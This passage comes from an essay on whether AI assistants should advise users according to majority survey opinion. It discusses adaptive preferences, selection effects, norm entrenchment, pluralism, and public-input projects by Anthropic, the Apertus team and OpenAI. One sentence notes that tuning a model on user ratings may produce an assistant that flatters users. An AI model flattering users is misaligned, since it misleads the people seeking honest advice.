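Counting only women's answers might not be enough. People tend to want less when they have fewer choices, which philosophers call adaptive preference. Jon Elster compared it to the fable of the fox who decides that the grapes he can't reach are sour. Amartya Sen and Martha Nussbaum applied the idea to women who accept unequal treatment because they have never had a realistic alternative. If 60% of women told the wife to stop working, some might have said so only because they think resistance is hopeless.

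Researchers can partly test whether answers reflect people's constraints. They could ask half the sample about the wife as described, and the other half about a wife with affordable childcare and a family that would accept either choice. If women's support for stopping fell from 60% to 25%, the original answers would mostly reflect the constraints. The same method would work for the eldest child's dilemma.

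Critics should use this objection carefully, because it can become an excuse to ignore anyone whose values they dislike. Some women would prefer to leave paid work under any conditions. And if the constraints are real, an answer adapted to them can help the wife cope, even if it is a poor guide to what she is owed.

An assistant could follow the majority except where that would violate someone's basic rights. Participants in Meta's 2023 forum moved towards such an exception when they discussed which local perspectives a chatbot should draw on. But someone has to decide which rights count and whether pressure from a husband violates them. The exception offers little protection if the majority decides, and if someone else does, the survey can no longer serve as ground truth in the cases where the answer matters most.

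### The person asking is not the average citizen

People who ask for advice also differ from people who answer surveys. Someone who is sure about staying has little reason to ask. Suppose that 10% of eldest children who lean towards staying consult an assistant, compared with 30% of those who lean towards leaving. If 55% of all eldest children lean towards staying, the share among those who ask is

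(0.55 × 0.10) / (0.55 × 0.10 + 0.45 × 0.30) = 29%

The majority's advice would then go against the inclination of 71% of the people who receive it, so an assistant can't defend it by saying that most of its users would agree. The advice may still be good, since people sometimes need to hear the opposite of what they want.

Following a custom can go against the wishes of everyone involved. *Whose Norms?* (Borah, Augenstein and Mihalcea, 2026) tested six models on conflicts between a local custom and a personal preference, such as whether a guest at an Indian dinner should wait for the host or start while the food is hot. When both the guest and the host preferred to ignore the custom, most models were more likely to set it aside, but a small Mistral model kept following it. An assistant that always followed the majority would similarly tell the eldest child to stay when both the child and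 the parents wanted the child to go.

The models also allowed users' personal preferences more often in Western and Latin American settings, and followed custom more often in most Asian and Middle Eastern ones. Country shifted their choices by 7.8%, age by 1% and gender by 0.7%. But when Borah and colleagues put conflicts between preference and custom to people in five countries, participants agreed with each other least when judging their own culture. This may be because people know how often their neighbours break local customs, but see foreign customs as fixed rules.

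For migrants, it is often unclear which majority to follow. In the three invented countries, 55% of people in country A say that the eldest child should stay, but only 25% in country C do. Suppose the parents live in A, while the eldest child has lived in C for ten years and is deciding whether to move back. The answer then depends on whether the assistant follows the majority in the parents' country or the child's. Borah and colleagues use the custom of the host's country, which works well for a dinner but not for a family spread over two countries.

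If an assistant follows the national majority, the views of small minorities hardly affect its advice. A religious group that makes up 5% of the population can change the national result by at most five percentage points, even if all its members change their minds. Breaking the results down by group helps only if the user mentions belonging to the group, and even then many members will disagree with its majority.

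### Could matching keep a norm from changing?

An assistant that follows the majority can also help that majority last. Suppose support for staying is 55%, and each year it falls a tenth of the way from its current level to 35%. Staying would lose its majority within three years.

Now suppose that the assistant recommends staying for as long as the latest survey shows a majority for it, and that each year this advice wins over 4% of the people who disagree. If s is the percentage who favour staying, the yearly change is

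−0.10 × (s − 35) + 0.04 × (100 − s)

Support then levels off at about 54%, so the assistant never has a reason to change its advice. Every survey is accurate, but the results partly reflect the assistant's influence. Old data would make the problem worse, since the assistant might keep repeating a majority view that no longer exists.

The 4% figure is invented, and the real effect could be much smaller. An assistant that opposed the majority could also speed up a change that people might later regret. Neither possibility shows which norm is better, but an assistant that recommends whatever is popular also influences popular opinion.

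### Does rejecting the majority also impose someone's values?

Defenders of matching have a good reply to all these objections. Advising the wife to keep her job rests on a view about equality in marriage, and somebody had to put that view into the model. If the majority's values are ruled out, the model will reflect the developer's instead, which matching was supposed to prevent.

No option is free of values, but some impose more than others. The wife is already under pressure from her husband, and an assistant that repeats the majority's view adds to it. The assistant can decline to repeat that view without telling her to defy him. It can ask whether she wants to stop working, explain what she would lose in income and pension rights, and warn her that his family may react badly, while leaving her free to give up the job.

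This answer gives special weight to her own choice, and not every culture ranks individual choice that highly. The defender's point that every alternative imposes some values therefore can't be fully answered. But by the same reasoning, following the majority also imposes values, and the defender still has to show that the majority's values are the fairest ones to impose.

Kazeev and Phan face the same objection to their floor. They respond by tying its requirements to standards other than public approval, such as the accuracy of a model's forecasts. This works well for factual accuracy but less well for the rule of law. They assess the rule of law by whether authorities apply rules predictably and impersonally, and a country could predictably enforce a law that lets husbands stop their wives from working. They treat unjust laws as a separate problem.

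The view of most people in a country is a sensible default for advice on manners. On family, work and money, the user may need to know that view, but the assistant shouldn't recommend something just because most people would.

### Alternatives to following the majority

If an assistant doesn't follow the majority, developers need another standard. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) summarises three proposals that Sorensen and colleagues made in 2024. Overton pluralism means presenting a spectrum of reasonable responses. Steerable pluralism means letting users or developers steer a model towards a particular perspective. Distributional pluralism means matching the spread of opinion in a population. Other philosophers and researchers would start from fair principles or from the duties of an adviser.

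| Approach | Reply to the eldest child | What a survey would contribute |
|---|---|---|
| Present the range of reasonable answers | Explain the case for each option | Answers that the developers hadn't thought of |
| Adapt to the individual | Ask what matters to the child, then advise on that basis | A starting guess when the user says little |
| Mirror the distribution | Say "stay" in 55% of conversations, "go and send money" in 30% and "leave it to the siblings" in 15% | The target itself |
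| Follow fair principles | Weigh the claims of the child, parents and siblings by rules that all of them could accept | Which rules people accept from each position in the family |
| Follow the norms of the adviser's role | Ask about the family, be honest and leave the decision to the child | What people think a good adviser should do |

Presenting the range of reasonable answers helps a user who hasn't thought of every option. But someone has to decide which answers are reasonable, and popularity is a poor test. A rule that included every answer with at least 10% support would include all three options in the original survey but leave out "go for a year, then decide again", which the survey didn't offer. In the wife's case, it would include giving up her career simply because many people favour it. A complete list is also little help to someone who has gone over the same options for weeks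 and wants a recommendation.

Adapting advice to the individual accounts for how the asker differs from the average citizen. However, people like hearing their own opinions. *Effects of Personality- and Opinion-Alignment in Human-AI Interaction* (Eder, Lechner and Jakesch, 2025) reports an experiment with 1,000 participants in which people preferred assistants that shared their opinions and considered them more trustworthy, competent, warm and persuasive. A developer who uses users' ratings to adapt a model may therefore end up with one that flatters them.

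An assistant should adapt to people's circumstances and goals without adopting all their beliefs. If an eldest child says their father can't climb stairs, the assistant should take that into account. If the child adds that the father will be fine alone, the assistant should ask how he will get to the bathroom.

Mirroring the distribution has one advantage over following the majority. If the assistant persuades the same share of people in every group, and its recommendations match the population's 55/30/15 split, it doesn't push opinion towards any option. In the example of the changing norm, support for staying would keep falling towards 35% if the survey was up to date. But the assistant would still choose at random what to recommend to each eldest child.

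Fair principles offer a way to handle disagreement without counting votes on each dilemma. Iason Gabriel argued in 2020 that developers should look for such principles rather than try to find the true moral theory and program it into machines. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Siddarth and colleagues, 2024) describes them as principles that "are widely held to be fair", identified through a process that gives nobody an arbitrary advantage. Gabriel and Geoff Keeling later added that developers must be able to justify an AI's behaviour to the people it affects, even though those people hold different values. In the eldest child's case, those people include the parents and siblings, who never took part in the conversation.

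One method Gabriel considered is John Rawls's veil of ignorance, in which people choose rules without knowing what position they will occupy. A survey can crudely imitate this by asking respondents to imagine being the eldest child, a parent or a younger sibling, with the role assigned at random.

| Rule | Accepted as eldest child | Accepted as parent | Accepted as younger sibling |
|---|---|---|---|
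| The eldest must stay | 45% | 75% | 80% |
| All the children share the cost of care | 80% | 75% | 70% |

In this invented result, most people accept the first rule on average, but the support comes mainly from those it would benefit. The second rule has majority support from every position, which makes it a better candidate for a fair principle. The eldest child still can't tell from it whether to go. Real respondents also can't forget whether they have ageing parents, so imagining the roles only partly removes self-interest.

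An assistant could instead be judged by norms for the adviser's role, which describe how a good adviser behaves. Tan Zhi-Xuan and colleagues reject the idea that aligning an AI means matching people's preferences. They propose standards suited to the AI's social role and negotiated by the people with a stake in it. A standard for everyday advice might require an assistant to ask about the siblings before recommending anything, to admit what it doesn't know, and to notice when someone is under pressure. People who disagree about whether the eldest child should stay could still agree on all three requirements.

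Kazeev and Phan object that negotiators with bad values may simply agree on norms that reflect them. In the wife's country, most people might agree that a good adviser supports the husband's authority. Role norms therefore need limits on what an adviser may help to impose, just as matching did. Even so, they suit everyday advice better than the other approaches, because they let the assistant consider the user's circumstances without having to agree with everything the user says. They also make surveys more manageable, because researchers would ask how people want an adviser to behave.

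### How Anthropic used public input

Collective Constitutional AI, a joint project of Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, was an early attempt to do this. Huang, Siddarth and colleagues recruited 1,002 American adults, chosen to resemble the population in age, gender, income and region, but screened out people who weren't familiar with generative AI. Participants voted on statements about how a chatbot should behave and could add their own. The researchers kept 275 of the 1,127 statements participants submitted, after removing duplicates and unsuitable ones.

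To avoid a tyranny of the majority, the researchers didn't simply choose the statements with the most votes. Software sorted participants into two opinion groups according to how they voted, then calculated each statement's group-aware consensus:

GAC(s) = Π P(agree | g, s)

P(agree | g, s) is the estimated probability that a random member of group g agrees with statement s, and Π means multiplying these probabilities over all the groups. A statement scores well only if every group tends to agree with it. If 95% of a group that makes up 90% of the population agreed with a statement, and 20% of the only other group agreed, overall support would be 87.5%, but the consensus score would be only 0.19.

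The next table applies the formula to the invented country, assuming that the opinion groups are its rural and urban populations, which are equal in size. The figures in the last row are new.

| Statement | Rural | Urban | Overall | Group-aware consensus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The AI should tell the eldest child to stay | 70% | 40% | 55% | 0.28 |
| The AI should tell the eldest child to go and send money | 18% | 42% | 30% | 0.08 |
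| The AI should ask about the siblings before recommending anything | 90% | 86% | 88% | 0.77 |

The cutoff in the real project was about 0.72, so only the statement about how to give advice would have passed. The public's statements were much less divisive than the eldest child's dilemma. The median statement scored 0.25 on an index that runs from 0 for unanimity to 1 for an even split between agreement and disagreement. A statement with 55% for and 45% against would score 0.90.

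The researchers turned the chosen statements into a constitution and trained one model on it, and they trained a second model the same way on Anthropic's own constitution. The two constitutions shared about half their ideas, but the public's put more emphasis on objectivity and on accessibility for people with disabilities. The model trained on the public's constitution showed less social bias than the other in all nine areas tested and performed about as well on language and mathematics.

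The model also matched Americans' opinions slightly less well, scoring 2 to 3 percentage points lower for every political group on OpinionQA, the test built from Pew's polls. Huang, Siddarth and colleagues think this is because the public had asked for impartiality, so the model declined to give an opinion more often. A benchmark based on opinion surveys would have penalised the model for doing what people wanted. The models are long out of date, but the experiment remains some of the best evidence that people may not want an AI to repeat the population's opinions.

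### Did the Swiss AI Charter come from the public?

*Apertus* (2025), the technical report on the Swiss open model Apertus, describes a charter of 11 articles based on Swiss constitutional values such as neutrality, consensus-building and respect for cultural diversity. The model's developers surveyed residents only after drafting the charter. They recruited 163 people through Prolific and a laboratory at ETH Zürich, and used the answers of the 88% who passed an attention check. Respondents read each article and said how far chatbots should follow it, from "always" to "always not".

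The report gives an average agreement of 97.3%, although its figures for the 11 articles average 96.4%. Both numbers leave out people who were neutral or unsure. Including them lowers agreement to about 91%, which is still very high. But the sample was small and not random, and respondents rated each article as a whole, so they could not express disagreement with just one of its three to nine requirements.

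The charter's principles are also too general to settle the eldest child's dilemma. One article covers respect for personal choice, and under another, the AI should handle conflicts between values openly. People who say "stay" and people who say "go" could both accept all of these principles. Respondents ranked knowledge and reasoning first and the article on conflicts between values relatively low, although it is probably the most relevant one to everyday advice.

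For controversial topics, the developers had another language model score replies by how well they followed the charter, then trained Apertus on the results. The public endorsed the charter's principles but didn't write them or judge the model's replies. Schlag's 2026 slides, *Democratizing the Foundation for Global Sovereign AI*, describe the charter as the team's "current view" of how AI models ought to behave. The developers plan to open it to wider participation. That could matter to many users, since *One year on, has Swiss AI model Apertus lived up to the hype?* (Ibrahim, 2026) reports over four million downloads.

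### What OpenAI adopted and declined

For *Collective alignment* (2025), OpenAI asked about 1,000 people in 19 countries about specific replies instead of general principles. All of them could read English, and roughly a third were in the United States. Each person reviewed 5 to 20 prompts on subjects where the ideal reply may be a matter of opinion, ranked four possible replies to each and explained the ranking. OpenAI then had GPT-5 Thinking rank the same replies according to the Model Spec, the company's public rules for how its models should behave.

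Participants agreed with the model's rankings about 80% of the time. Agreement was high on fairness, objectivity and honesty about uncertainty. Most disagreements concerned political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience or conspiracy theories. The 80% is only a rough measure of support for the rules. OpenAI had trained the ranking model on data related to human preferences, so the model may have applied vague rules in ways that people tend to like.

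Researchers and AI models turned the disagreements into proposed changes, which the company reviewed internally. *Collective alignment* (2025), a summary by the software vendor OwnYourAI, describes three of the outcomes.

| Proposal | Outcome | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| State that political content for a broad audience is allowed whatever the topic, politician or party, unless it is manipulative | Adopted | It clarified an existing rule |
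| Allow more political content tailored to particular audiences | Declined | It could enable individual political targeting on a large scale |
| Allow erotica for consenting adults | Deferred | OpenAI had already intended to allow it, but safeguards needed more work |

OpenAI explained that participants had judged individual prompts and may not have considered wider social effects, such as mass political persuasion. A survey about the eldest child could have the same problem. A respondent who reads about one family may reasonably say "go" without considering what would happen to a region if an assistant told every eldest child to leave.

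OpenAI's explanation is sensible, but it also shows that the company, not the surveyed public, made the final decision. LLMBase's *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025) makes the same point. OpenAI also acknowledged that it hadn't checked the final proposals with participants and that no single default would satisfy everyone.

In January 2026, the company released more detailed data from the project. *CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026) describes about 15,000 criteria for judging replies to 986 prompts. Participants wrote some of the criteria and rated how much each one mattered. The researchers also made a shorter version with up to four highly rated, compatible criteria for each prompt, and acknowledged that this version often reflects the dominant views among the participants.

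In a follow-up with 982 people, individuals preferred the reply that scored higher on the criteria in slightly over 60% of comparisons. When the researchers combined everyone's rankings, the scores matched the group's order for about 75% of pairs. The criteria were thus a better guide to the group's preferences than to an individual's.

In one prompt that tested following the majority on everyday advice, a parent wanted help talking to a child about "our beliefs on being gay" but didn't say what those beliefs were. The four main criteria included keeping a neutral tone and affirming that same-sex relationships are as morally legitimate as heterosexual ones. GPT-5 Thinking met all four, and the chat version of GPT-5 met two. Hitzig and colleagues suggest removing a criterion that some people dispute, such as encouraging the parent to express unconditional love, to see whether the ranking changes.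 Removing that one leaves the ranking the same, because the thinking model would still meet all three remaining criteria and the chat model only two.

A religious parent might object that the criterion about moral legitimacy contradicts the beliefs they wanted help explaining. Here, following the participants' dominant view would favour a liberal answer over a traditional one, the reverse of the wife's case. The parent could fairly complain that strangers' views had overridden their own. But the child, who may be gay, will also live with the results of the advice, and took part in neither the survey nor the conversation.
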